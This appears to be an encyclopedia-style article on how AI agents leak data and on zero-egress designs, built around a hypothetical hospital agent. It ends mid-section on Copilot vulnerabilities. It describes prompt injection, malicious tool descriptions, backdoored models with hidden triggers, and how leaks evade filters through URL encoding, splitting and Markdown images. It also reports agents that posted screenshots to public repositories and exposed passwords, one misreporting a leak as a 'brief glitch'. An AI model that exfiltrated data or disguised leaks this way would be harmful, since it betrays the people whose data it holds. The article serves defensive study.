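# Data exfiltration by AI agents and zero-egress architectures

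## What an agent holds and what counts as data leaving

Data exfiltration is the transfer of data to someone who has no right to it. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling software tools, such as a file search or an email program, and acting on the results. Companies connect agents to mailboxes, customer records and source code, and let them send messages and fetch web pages, because agents are of little use without this access. The same program then reads private data and acts on the outside world, so an attack or a mistake can send the data to the wrong people. A zero-egress architecture tries to prevent this by leaving the agent no route through which sensitive data could get out.

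### The agent loop

A hospital might use an agent only to read patient files and draft referral letters to specialists. A doctor asks for a letter to a cardiologist. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles the context, which is everything the model can read at that step. At first, the context contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the doctor's request. The model then writes either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs, such as a request to open the patient's record. The model cannot open anything itself, so the harness carries out the call, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. This repeats until the model writes an answer with no tool call, and that answer is the letter.

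Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and each new prompt contains the whole previous one, so a record that the agent opened at its second step is still in the model's context at its fiftieth. When the context grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, but a summary of a patient's file still contains information about the patient.

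So sensitive material accumulates in the agent's context. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (He, 2026) lists tool results, the model's reasoning and the user's messages among the things that build up there. In the hospital, these include diagnoses, drug lists and a good deal of text by other people, such as the family doctor's letter, a note from the patient's daughter and a scanned report from a clinic abroad. Passwords and access keys also enter the context if a developer pastes one into the instructions or the agent opens a file that contains one. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to keep credentials outside the context and have a separate service issue short-lived ones for each task.

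An agent may also hold memory, which consists of notes that the harness saves from one session and loads into the next. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes memory as especially sensitive because it gathers facts from many past conversations, so one bad run can expose them all. A hospital agent with a memory shared across patients could put one patient's history into another patient's letter.

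### Where the hospital draws its line

Egress is any transfer of data out of the boundary around the machines, accounts and people allowed to hold the sensitive data. Exfiltration is egress that reaches someone without authorisation.

Suppose the hospital runs both the harness and the model on its own servers. Its boundary includes those servers, the records system and the accounts of the clinicians who treat the patient. The public web and the company that made the model are outside the boundary. So is a colleague who uses the same network but has no part in the patient's care. The cardiologist at another hospital is also outside, but needs to receive the letter, so a doctor reads the draft and decides to send it. Security researchers call this kind of deliberate decision a release, or declassification.

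An organization can own the computer and still send data outside. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) gives the example of wildlife cameras that alert rangers to animals or intruders. A park can run the image-recognition model on its own machine, but if the cameras send their pictures through a commercial mailbox, the mail provider still handles every picture. Similarly, OpenAI notes that a harness on a company's own device may send prompts, retrieved documents and tool results to a model that runs elsewhere. With a remote model, the hospital's patient files would cross the boundary during normal work.

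### Prompt injection and Willison's three conditions

A language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text. *Silent Egress* (2026) describes how an agent's software merges the operator's trusted instructions with web pages and search results into that stream. Codex labels each item with a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it, but the label doesn't prevent the model from following instructions in a low-weight item. An attacker can therefore plant instructions in material the model reads and may get the model to follow them, which is called prompt injection. The software developer Willison, who coined the term, named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a stranger's text as a command (*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, 2025).

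Planted text alone steals nothing. Willison names three conditions that together let an attacker take data:

- the agent has access to private data;
- the agent reads untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control;
- the agent can communicate with the outside in a way that could carry the data.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) shows why all three have to hold, using an imaginary email assistant. A spam message tells the assistant to collect the contents of the inbox and forward them to the sender. If the assistant reads mail only from trusted people, the instruction never enters its context. If it works in a test environment with no real inbox, the instruction arrives and there is nothing to take. And if it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person checks every draft, the private mail has nowhere to go. The theft is a chain, and it fails wherever a link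 is missing. Meta's rule follows from this: within one session an agent should have at most two of the three properties, and an agent that needs all of them should work under supervision. (Meta's third property is wider than Willison's, since it also covers changes to other systems.)

The link the hospital can give up is the agent's ability to send data out. The agent needs the patient files to write the letters, and the hospital can hardly keep out untrusted text, because outsiders wrote much of what is in a medical record. Software vendors have mostly made the same choice. Willison lists more than a dozen products that researchers broke with this kind of attack, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot, and reports that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out.

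Models may eventually learn to ignore planted instructions, and they have already become much better at it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. Anthropic later reported stronger results for Claude Opus 5. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack worked in 129 browser scenarios, and on a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. This improvement would stop many casual attacks, but it does not give a hospital a guarantee, because an attacker can keep writing letters and needs only one of them to work.

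Stopping data from leaving is harder than it sounds, though. Willison points out that a tool which loads an image, or just shows the user a link to click, can carry data to an attacker. OpenAI discusses an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies, much like the hospital's, and warns that human approval of the outgoing message doesn't prevent disclosure through another permitted path.

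### Leaks from components and from mistakes

Leaks can come from an outside attacker, a malicious component in the agent's own equipment, or a mistake the agent makes with no attacker present.

The outsider does not need a faulty tool. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) reports a test of an agent with two skills, add-ons that give an agent new abilities. One could read an Outlook inbox and the other could send email to any address. The user asked the agent to check the mail and handle whatever needed attention. The inbox contained a phishing message from a supposed business partner, and the agent sent data to the attacker. Neither skill was malicious, so a reviewer who inspected them one at a time would have passed both.

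A malicious component enters an agent's system when someone installs it. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) recounts a demonstration, published by the security firm Invariant Labs in April 2025, that used the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to agents. A tool that offered a random fact of the day later changed its description to make the agent send the user's WhatsApp history to an attacker's number through the legitimate WhatsApp tool. Permission prompts did not help because the user had already approved that tool. A filter on incoming messages would not have helped either, because the hostile text was in the fact tool's description.

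Other software on the same device can also exploit an agent's access to the user's data. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that the firm Manifold Security found that Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, never checked whether a click came from a person, so any other browser extension could make it read the user's mail, documents and calendar. *Who Asked for My Data?* (2026) tested hostile phone apps that ask an agent for data from the user's other apps. The apps put instructions on the screen and blocked the task until the agent complied. This combination succeeded in every trial of the comparison. When the researchers removed the block, so that the agent could finish its task without handing over the data, the success rate fell to 51.92%. When they kept the block but removed the instructions, it fell to 1.79%.

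The model itself could be the bad component, if someone tampered with its training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* writes the requirements for a leak in that case as a logical formula:

S ∧ T ∧ A ∧ E ∧ R

The leak requires five conditions: the agent has access to a secret (S), something triggers the hidden behaviour (T), the agent has the authority to propose or carry out an action (A), an egress path is open (E), and an adversary can receive or decode the result (R). If any one of these is false, the leak fails. Untrusted content is not a separate condition. The trigger could be something quite ordinary, so a hospital that screened every incoming letter would still be exposed. It would be safe from this particular leak if no egress path were open.

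Data can also leave by mistake, without an attacker. A hospital agent that looks up a rare diagnosis on a public search engine, and includes the patient's name in the query, has leaked the name. The software around the model can also make the mistake. In *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran several agents in a home full of connected lights, switches and sensors. They gave one agent, on a phone, 109 kilobytes of sensor data, which was more than its local model could take. The framework passed the job to a cloud model without notifying anyone. The agent mentioned only a "brief glitch", and the researchers could see that data had left only by capturing the network traffic. They had caused the overload on purpose and warn that an attacker could do the same, but an unusually long patient file might also have this effect. A closed exit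 protects against such mistakes. Meta's rule does not, as Meta itself states, and Willison's conditions don't cover them because they describe theft.

### What "zero egress" promises

Vendors and researchers use several phrases that sound like the same assurance. They differ in what they promise and in who makes the promise.

| Term | What it promises | Who promises it to whom |
|---|---|---|
| Zero egress | Sensitive data has no permitted route out of the boundary | The operator, to the people whose data the agent reads |
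| Air gap | No network connection exists between the system and the outside | The operator, to whoever relies on the system's isolation |
| Zero data retention | The provider does not store prompts and replies once it has answered | The model provider, to its customer |
| Data residency | Processing or storage stays in a named country or region | The provider, to a customer who often has to satisfy a regulator |
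| "No training on your data" | The provider does not use the customer's data to train models | The provider, to its customer |

The last three concern data that the provider already has. *Zero Data Retention in LLM-based Enterprise AI Assistants* (2025) describes how Salesforce's Agentforce replaces sensitive items such as Social Security numbers with tokens, then sends the prompt to an outside model company. Salesforce promises that the company won't store the prompt or train on it. But the prompt has still left, and a description of a patient's accident can identify the patient even when every number is masked. A promise only not to train on prompts is narrower, because the provider can still keep them for as long as its retention terms allow.

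Data residency determines where the data is located but not who can read it there. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic lets customers choose processing in the United States or worldwide, OpenAI lets eligible accounts set a region for a project, and Google adds controls on the network perimeter. The software company Red Hat uses "air gap" only for physical separation. It calls a network "restricted" if a connection may exist but firewalls and similar controls limit the traffic. Many systems described as air-gapped are probably restricted by this definition.

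"Zero egress" has no agreed definition. Cloudflare uses the phrase to mean that customers pay no fee to take data out of its storage service, which is close to the opposite of the security meaning. Red Hat sells "egress zero" clusters, groups of machines that fetch their system software over Amazon's private network instead of the public internet. In *Spyre-Accelerated Retrieval-Augmented Generation on IBM LinuxONE* (2026), the phrase means that every component runs on one large computer, although the answers still leave that computer to reach the people who asked.

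Studies of agents and clinical software also differ on what counts as data leaving. Zhan and colleagues measured zero bytes of external traffic from their home devices in normal operation, but they did not count the agents' calls to cloud models, which went over the internet. *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) draws the boundary around a single phone. Three small models on the phone suggest psychiatric diagnoses, and the app opens no network connection while they run. A clinician can still authorise the export of a record. The paper calls the app's protection "architectural rather than contractual" because it depends on how the software works, whereas a cloud service would ask the patient to rely on a provider's agreements and security practices. That seems the right distinction to base a definition on, though the export option shows that even a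 strict design needs a way for data to leave.

From here on, a zero-egress architecture is a design in which the agent's workload has no permitted route for sensitive data to leave the boundary. The definition applies only once someone has specified the boundary and the data. It allows network connections inside the boundary, and it allows data to be released if the agent does not control the decision. Because it covers only permitted routes, it does not by itself rule out signals hidden in allowed traffic, a difficulty that the computer scientist Butler Lampson named the confinement problem in 1973. The hospital's agent can read the whole file and write the letter, but it has no tool that sends anything. The doctor sends the letter from a separate mail program that the agent cannot operate.

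## Leaks through tool calls

So far the hospital's agent has had no tool that reaches outside the boundary, but most organisations want an agent that can do more. Suppose the hospital adds a tool that fetches public web pages, so that the agent can check drug interactions before it writes a letter. Every call to this tool sends data out as well as bringing it in. The harness sends a remote server a request for the page, and the model writes that request with the patient's whole file in its context.

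### How an argument carries data out

The model writes the inputs of a tool call, called arguments, as text, so anything in the context can end up in them. A harness may check that an argument has the right form, for instance that a web address is valid. But a valid address can still contain a person's name and diagnosis after the name of the site.

| Tool call | Where the data sits | Who can read it afterwards |
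|---|---|---|
| Fetching a web page | The part of the address after the site's name | Whoever runs the site |
| Searching the web | The search terms | The search company |
| Sending a message | The text, subject line or attachment | The recipient and the mail provider |
| Saving a change to a public code repository (a commit) | The files, or the note describing the change | Anyone |
| Calling a tool on a third party's server | Any input the tool accepts | Whoever runs the server |

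The third-party server is easy to overlook, because the user sees only a tool with a name and a purpose. A tool that books hospital transport needs an address and a time. If its form also has a free-text field for "background", the model may fill the field with the patient's history just to be helpful. (Images and links in the agent's answer can also leak data, without a tool call.)

An attacker could use the web tool to steal patient data from the hospital. Suppose a doctor asks the agent for a referral letter for a woman with dementia and an irregular heartbeat. The agent opens her record, and the harness adds it to the context together with a scanned report from a clinic abroad. The attacker has planted an instruction in that report for any software that reads it to look up the patient on a reference site, which the attacker runs. The model then writes a call to the web tool with her name,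 date of birth and diagnoses in the address. The request is well formed and the hospital has approved the tool, so the harness sends the request. The attacker's server records the address and returns a harmless page about heart drugs. The agent finishes the letter, and the doctor reads it, finds nothing wrong and sends it.

Nothing in the letter shows what happened. The doctor reviewed the wrong text, and too late to stop the leak. The hospital could have stopped it after the model wrote the address and before the request went out, but only if software had examined the request then.

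### An experiment with hostile web pages

*Silent Egress*, published in February 2026, measured a leak of almost exactly this kind. Researchers at eBay used local machines to run an agent with a web tool, a server that produced hostile pages, and a second server that acted as the attacker and recorded whatever it received. They put a made-up secret directly into the agent's context and always asked it to summarise a page. The agent's software previewed the page automatically, so the planted instructions could enter the context through text that a human visitor would not see, such as the page's description for search engines.

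The researchers varied the attack in three ways. They put the instructions in the page's title, its description, its body or the text of a link. They served the page directly or through a chain of redirects, which forward a visitor from one address to another. They told the agent to send the secret either whole or in four pieces, one per request. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

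The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 runs, or 88%. (The paper's summary gives the figure as about 89%.) It never did so in 120 further runs with harmless pages, so the planted text must have caused the leaks. In 95% of the successful attacks, the final answer was an ordinary summary with no trace of the secret, so a check on the visible answer would have missed the leak. Such checks are still useful against people who steal data by asking for it. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recovered 74.3% of the records behind an agent's tools through ordinary-looking questions in *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents*.

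Splitting the secret made each request look more innocent. The researchers measured this with a quantity they call Leak@1:

Leak@1 = (runs whose first outgoing request contains sensitive data) ÷ (all runs)

It fell 73%, from 0.967 for whole secrets to 0.263 for split ones. Splitting also made the attack less reliable, since the model had to keep track of the pieces over several calls. Averaged over the conditions, the agent contacted the attacker in 99% of runs with a whole secret and 77% of runs with a split one.

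The reported drop may be too large. The paper defines even a single fragment as sensitive data, so most of the split runs that sent anything should have counted as leaks, and Leak@1 should have been much closer to 77%. Perhaps the measuring software failed to recognise the fragments, as a filter also would.

The paper then compares defences, with 30 runs for each. All the runs used the simplest attack, which puts the instructions in the body of the page and sends the secret whole.

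| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send the secret | Runs in which the secret got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| A warning in the standing instructions | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Markers around outside text, labelling it untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and markers together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Allowlist of permitted sites | 100% | 0% |
| Block on suspicious-looking addresses | 83.3% | 0% |

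The warning and the markers are part of the prompt, so they work only if the model responds to them. The allowlist restricts, at the network level, which destinations the tool can contact. With it on, the planted text fooled the agent in every run, but the allowlist blocked every request.

This result is less surprising than the table suggests, because the researchers chose an attacker's address that was plainly outside the list of permitted sites. They warn that a real attacker might go through one of those sites instead. The block on suspicious addresses is weaker still, because it looks for features such as unusual domain endings and the word "steal", and an attacker can choose an address without them. Still, the comparison supports putting the control after the model, where a fooled model can't switch it off.

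### How current models compare

The tests used qwen2.5:7b, a small model from 2024 with seven billion parameters. The set-up also favoured the attacker, since the secret was in plain view and the model had almost no standing instructions. *Silent Egress* suggests that larger models could do worse, because a model that follows instructions better might also follow planted ones better.

The system cards of frontier models, which are the test reports that developers publish with a new model, suggest the opposite. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports, from an August 2026 update to OpenAI's card, that instructions hidden in material the agent processed succeeded 3.77% of the time against the version called Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. When the attacker typed to Sol directly, the rate was about 0.05%. For Anthropic's Claude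 Fable 5, Digital Applied (2026) reports a success rate of 0.41% on coding tasks, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The attacks in that test adapted to the model's responses, with 200 attempts per scenario. In September 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an outside benchmark of planted instructions. Both companies have released newer models since, and today's rates may well be lower.

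These numbers come from different attacks and test environments, so they are not directly comparable. TechRepublic also points out that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use. But the gap between 88% and a few percent is too wide for differences in testing alone to explain. A hospital that uses a current model faces a much smaller risk from each hostile document than the eBay experiment suggests.

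The risk adds up over many documents, though. If each attempt had a 3.77% chance and the attempts were independent, an attacker who sent 20 letters would have a 54% chance that at least one worked (1 − 0.9623²⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists one version of a trick will probably resist the next, so this is only a rough guide. And people do make such attempts. According to Freestone (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat*, researchers at Google and Forcepoint reported in spring 2026 that attackers were using planted instructions against production systems. (Freestone works for a company that sells data controls.)

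### A tool that attracts the context

Models have become better at resisting text that gives them orders. A malicious tool can get around this resistance simply with a description that makes handing over the context look like the correct way to use the tool.

A malicious tool can't read an agent's context directly, because it receives only what the agent writes into its inputs. For a leak, the agent has to choose the tool and fill its inputs with the context, and the tool's code then has to send them to the attacker. Earlier researchers had shown how to get a tool chosen and how to hide the forwarding code. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) shows how to get the agent to put its context into the inputs.

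The researchers trained a language model, Qwen-3-8B, to write names and descriptions for tools. They simulated 800 users, each with a request, an earlier conversation and a few legitimate tools, in areas such as medicine, travel and email. They then added a candidate tool to each set and had an agent handle the request. The model earned a reward if the agent chose the candidate, and a larger one if the agent also accurately copied its context into the tool's inputs. After training, the descriptions contained no suspicious commands and read like documentation for a useful tool that needs full background information.

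In tests on 200 new simulated users, with the model used in training, the agent chose the malicious tool in 92% of cases when the target was the user's request, 89% when it was the conversation history, and 86% when it was the list of installed tools. On six other models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, the rates ranged from 56% to 85%. The hardest test used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 20 tools to choose from. It picked the malicious tool in 22 of 100 cases, and in those cases it handed over nearly all of the conversation.

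The 22% rate is far above the injection rates in the system cards, perhaps partly because Sonnet 4.6 is not the newest model. But Jia and colleagues found that the more capable models in their set tended to be more vulnerable, perhaps because they take more care to provide what a tool's description specifies. So *Silent Egress* may have been right about instruction-following after all, at least for this kind of attack.

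Such a tool can take data only if someone has installed it, and the tests assumed that someone had. In most cases the agent called the malicious tool before any other, so in the hospital the tool would get the doctor's request and the earlier conversation, but not a record that the agent hadn't opened yet. That could still be a lot if the doctor had spent the morning discussing patients with the agent.

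Jia and colleagues tested whether automated review can catch malicious tools before installation. They gave four detectors 200 malicious tool descriptions and 200 honest ones. The detectors rarely raised a false alarm, but they missed between 97% and 100% of the malicious tools. One of them, Ant Group's MCPScan, is designed to check this type of tool, yet its check of the descriptions missed every malicious one. Restricting a tool's access to files doesn't help either, because the agent itself sends it the data.

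The researchers also tested models with extra training to resist planted instructions. Two of these chose the malicious tool in at most 10% of cases, compared with at least 34% for their base model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But the base model picked the right tool for a legitimate task only 18% of the time, so it is unclear how much the same training would protect an agent capable enough to be useful.

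### A model with a hidden trigger

A hospital might run an open model on its own servers so that no prompt reaches an outside company. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, April 2026) describes an attack on organisations that do this, called Back-Reveal. The attacker takes an open model, trains it further and publishes it as a specialist, for example an assistant for people who care for dementia patients. The extra training adds a hidden behaviour that certain words trigger.

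The trigger words are ones a real user would type. In the medical version, the trigger could be the name of a dementia drug, donepezil, or the words "caregiver" and "support" in the same question. When the trigger appears, the model calls the tool that reads the user's stored details and past conversations. It then encodes those details in the address of what looks like a search request and sends it to a server disguised as a source of reference material. The server returns something relevant, and the user gets a helpful answer. A doctor's question about the woman with dementia could set this off even if there were no hostile letter in the file.

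Zhang and Pei built the trigger into three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-Nemo (12 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-20b. They tried triggers of one to five words in medicine, education and video streaming, and tested each combination on 1,000 questions that contained the trigger. Depending on the combination, the model read the stored details and then contacted the attacker in 94.3% to 98.8% of cases. On 5,000 everyday questions without a deliberate trigger, the hidden behaviour appeared about 1% of the time for one-word triggers and at most 0.3% of the time for longer ones. Scores on a general test of conversation fell by less than 1%. A hospital that tested the model before adopting it would probably see a normal, competent assistant.

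The attacker's server can also shape its replies so that the model draws out more facts in later turns. Zhang and Pei calculated that the attacker would have nearly eight of ten personal details after five turns, assuming the user keeps cooperating and each successful turn reveals up to two new facts. They did not measure this, and they describe it as an upper bound because real users change the subject or stop answering.

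Two widely used protections, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, made almost no difference to the basic leak. In these tests they checked the text that a search returned, but the stolen data left in the request. Zhang and Pei recommend two measures that running the model in-house does not provide: restricting which servers a tool can contact, and separating access to stored data from access to the network. They did not test either measure, but both follow from how the attack works.

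### Leaks with no attacker

Agents also send data out because it helps them finish a task. The largest case so far came to light in September 2026. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security firm Glow Labs found the screenshots in more than 900 repositories, posted by developers at over 300 organisations. The screenshots showed customer billing records and unreleased products, among other things.

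Developers often ask a coding agent to prove that a change to a screen works, and the natural proof is a screenshot. GitHub, where most of these developers keep their code, lets people attach images to a proposed change only through a web browser. Coding agents work from the command line, so some put the images somewhere public and linked to them. At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent created a public repository in the developer's personal account and posted screenshots of a utility company's billing records. The manufacturer's security staff didn't notice, because the agent ran on the developer's laptop and the account was outside the manufacturer's own area of GitHub.

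The method could also spread. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved it as a reusable skill within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings.

Glow Labs reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code running Opus 5, on a test version of Minesweeper. The agent couldn't attach its screenshots, reasoned that it had to host them elsewhere, and created a public repository. Opus 5 strongly resists planted instructions, but that resistance didn't help because the test contained none. A hospital agent that couldn't attach a large scan to a referral might similarly turn to a file-sharing site.

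Passwords also leak by accident. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, November 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the computer's environment variables instead. These are settings that the operating system passes to programs, and developers often keep passwords in them. The assistant exposed live passwords, including some for production systems, and access tokens for a personnel system. The mistake was part of a pattern, as the assistant had read entire configuration files over ten sessions.

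Another leak reported that month came from a permission prompt. Claude Code asks before it runs a command, and the user can answer "Yes, and don't ask again". Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) explains that developers had typed passwords into some of the commands they approved. The program saved the approved commands, often word for word, in a settings file inside the project's folder, so developers who published the project also published the file.

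InternetUA's *Claude Code допоміг злити на GitHub 31 тисячу паролів і ключів* (2026) reports that the security firm Apiiro found about 104,000 public copies of the file, of which 1,122, or roughly 1%, contained real secrets. Another firm, GitGuardian, found 31,088 different secrets in 23,276 repositories, and 5,343 of them still worked when it found them. People had published most of these files themselves, but in 263 repositories the agent or its automation had made the commit. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) adds that Apiiro found secrets in chat transcripts that developers had stored with their code. Of the 16 coding agents Apiiro compared, only Claude Code saved the full command in the project folder by default. Users had reported the problem as early as August 2025. Anthropic's documentation advises keeping the file out of shared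 code, and the head of Claude Code has said the team is considering a built-in scan for secrets.

It is harder to establish how often this happens with AI-written code in general. TurboGeek's *29 Million Secrets Leaked* reports that AI-assisted commits leak secrets at roughly twice the baseline rate, and that 29 million secrets were detected on GitHub in 2025, up 34% in a year. The assistants may not be the cause of the higher rate, since people who use them may be less experienced or may work on projects that need more access keys. Whatever the cause, 64% of the secrets that first leaked in 2022 still worked in 2025.

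### What pattern-matching filters miss

Many companies already run data-loss prevention software, which examines outgoing traffic and blocks material that should stay inside. Much of it works by matching patterns. A filter might look for a ten-digit patient number, the word "password", an exact sentence from a confidential file, or a string of characters random enough to be an access key. These checks are worth having because they catch careless copying, but they do much worse against language models, which are good at changing the form of text before it leaves.

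Paraphrase is the simplest change. Jia and colleagues compared what the agent sent, A, with the original context, C, by counting how many small edits would turn one into the other:

wording match = 1 − edits(A, C) ÷ (length of the longer text)

In the Claude Code test, the wording match was 0.77, so nearly a quarter of the text differed, but a second score, which compares meaning, was 0.96. Almost all the valuable information had leaked in partly different words, and a filter that searched for exact sentences could have missed much of it. In the hospital case, every neighbour would recognise "a retired teacher from the lighthouse cottage who no longer knows her son", even though the description contains no name, number or diagnosis.

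Splitting defeats filters that examine one request at a time. *Silent Egress* included a filter for random-looking strings that used Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly a text uses its different characters:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the text that consists of character i. Access keys usually score between 4.5 and 5.5 bits, and the filter blocked any value longer than ten characters that scored above 4.0. But a string of n characters can't score more than log₂ n, so a four-character piece scores at most 2 bits, and the filter ignored values that short anyway. Lowering the threshold would make the filter block legitimate searches, because ordinary English scores around 4 bits. The paper recommends comparing all the requests in a session, which is a better approach but requires storing and matching far more traffic.

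Encoding the data stops a keyword filter from finding the patient's name. Back-Reveal used Base64url, a standard way of writing any data with letters, digits and two punctuation marks so that it fits in a web address. A filter can decode Base64url and search again, or flag long unreadable strings, as Zhang and Pei suggest. But there are many other encodings, and a model can also translate the text into another language.

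In the *Silent Egress* tests, the keyword and entropy filters let nothing out, but this is not very reassuring because the attack sent the secret whole and undisguised. The results are also odd. The agent tried to send the secret in only 23.3% of the runs with the keyword filter and in none with the entropy filter, although a filter that acts after the model has written its request shouldn't change what the model writes. Outside the laboratory, filters miss even undisguised data. InternetUA reports that existing scanners had overlooked 215 of the secrets exposed in the Claude Code leak.

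Stricter filters have a different problem. Jia and colleagues point out, in discussing checks on tool inputs, that legitimate tools need context too. The hospital's agent can't check a drug interaction without naming the drugs, and the same list of drugs could be a proper query to a medical reference site or part of a stolen record. A filter that reads only the words can't tell the two apart, and detection is even harder if the order or timing of the requests carries the information.

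## Leaks through links, images and trusted services

The hospital could remove the web tool again, leaving an agent that only reads patient files and writes letters. Data could still leak when a doctor opens a draft letter in a web browser, because the browser has an internet connection even though the agent has none.

### How a displayed answer sends data out

Chat programs usually show formatted text. The model marks up its answer, often in a notation called Markdown, and the program turns the marks into headings, links and pictures. For each picture, the answer contains only a web address, and the browser requests the picture from that address as soon as the answer appears.

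Suppose the scanned report from the clinic abroad contains a planted instruction to end each letter with a small image from the attacker's site and to put the patient's details in the image's address. The model writes the letter and adds the image. When the doctor opens the draft, the browser requests the image from the attacker's server, and the request contains the woman's name and diagnoses. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) warns that users may never notice such a request because the browser makes it in the background. The image could also be a transparent dot. The agent has only opened a file and written some text, so a log of its tool calls would look normal.

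Many chat apps fetch a linked page to show a preview with its title and a picture. If the hospital's agent posted its summaries in a staff chat, that fetch could send a patient's details to an attacker before any of the staff had read the message.

| What the agent writes | What makes the request | What the reader has to do |
|---|---|---|
| An image in an answer | The reader's browser or chat app | Open the answer |
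| A link in a chat message | The chat app, to build a preview | Nothing |
| A link without a preview | The reader's browser | Click the link |
| A small web page shown inside the chat | The reader's browser, to load fonts and background pictures | Look at the page |
| A document that contains a link | A service that processes stored files | Nothing |

The usual protection is a Content Security Policy, a list that a website sends to the browser naming the domains from which the page may load images, fonts and other material. If the hospital's policy permitted only the hospital's own servers, the browser would refuse to request the attacker's image, whatever the model had written.

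Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, reported image leaks in ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Microsoft added such a policy to Bing Chat in May 2023. Researchers have since repeatedly found ways around the policies in Bing Chat's successors, which Microsoft calls Copilot.

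### Microsoft Copilot, 2025 to 2026

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for businesses that can search a user's email, calendar and files. Copilot Personal is the consumer version. The severity scores below use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10.

| Case | Entry point | Path out | CVSS score | Date fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An email that Copilot retrieved | An image fetched through Microsoft Teams | 9.3 | May 2025 |
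| SearchLeak | One click on a Microsoft link | An image fetched through Bing | 6.5 | Early June 2026 |
| CoSnitch | One click on a Copilot link | Copilot's own tool for reading web pages | 8.8 | 18 August 2026 |
| ReLeak, code | An email that Copilot retrieved | A direct connection from the place where Copilot runs code | 8.6 | 17 September 2026 |
| ReLeak, files | An email that Copilot retrieved | A Microsoft service that processes stored files | Not confirmed | 11 November 2026 |
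| ReLeak, images | An email that Copilot retrieved | An image fetched through Bing | Not confirmed | 15 November 2026 |

**EchoLeak.** Aim Labs, the research team of Aim Security, disclosed this attack on the business version of Copilot in June 2025. The attacker sent the user an email containing planted instructions. When the user later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot retrieved the email along with other material and followed the instructions. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim only has to use the product normally. The stolen data left in the address of an image. The address belonged to Microsoft Teams, which Copilot's policy permitted, and Teams then fetched an address the attacker had chosen.

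*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026), from the security firm Varonis, described an attack on Copilot that needed one click. The link led to Microsoft's own site, so a filter that looks for suspicious domains would let it through. The link contained a search query, which Copilot treated as instructions to find an email and put its subject line into the address of an image.

As a safeguard against such images, Microsoft's software wrapped each finished Copilot answer so that the browser would show any image code as plain text. But the browser displays an answer while the model is still writing it, so it requested the image before the wrapping took effect. The Content Security Policy didn't stop the request either, because the address belonged to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing can search for a picture using an address supplied by the user, so its servers fetched the attacker's address, which contained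 the subject line.

A subject line may sound like a small loss, but it can contain a login code. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* notes that such codes often stay valid for several minutes, and that the attack could reach anything the user was allowed to open. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, although its CVSS score was only 6.5, partly because the victim had to click. (TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* gives a score of 10, but The Next Web found 6.5 in both Microsoft's record and the US vulnerability database.)

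**CoSnitch.** Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a related flaw in the consumer version of Copilot. The attacker again put instructions into a link, and an undocumented setting in the link made Copilot carry them out as soon as the page loaded. Copilot would finish the task even if the user closed the tab immediately. In one test, it searched a connected Gmail account and found an email containing a password. The researchers also showed how Copilot could put what it found into a web address and open that address with its tool for summarising web pages.

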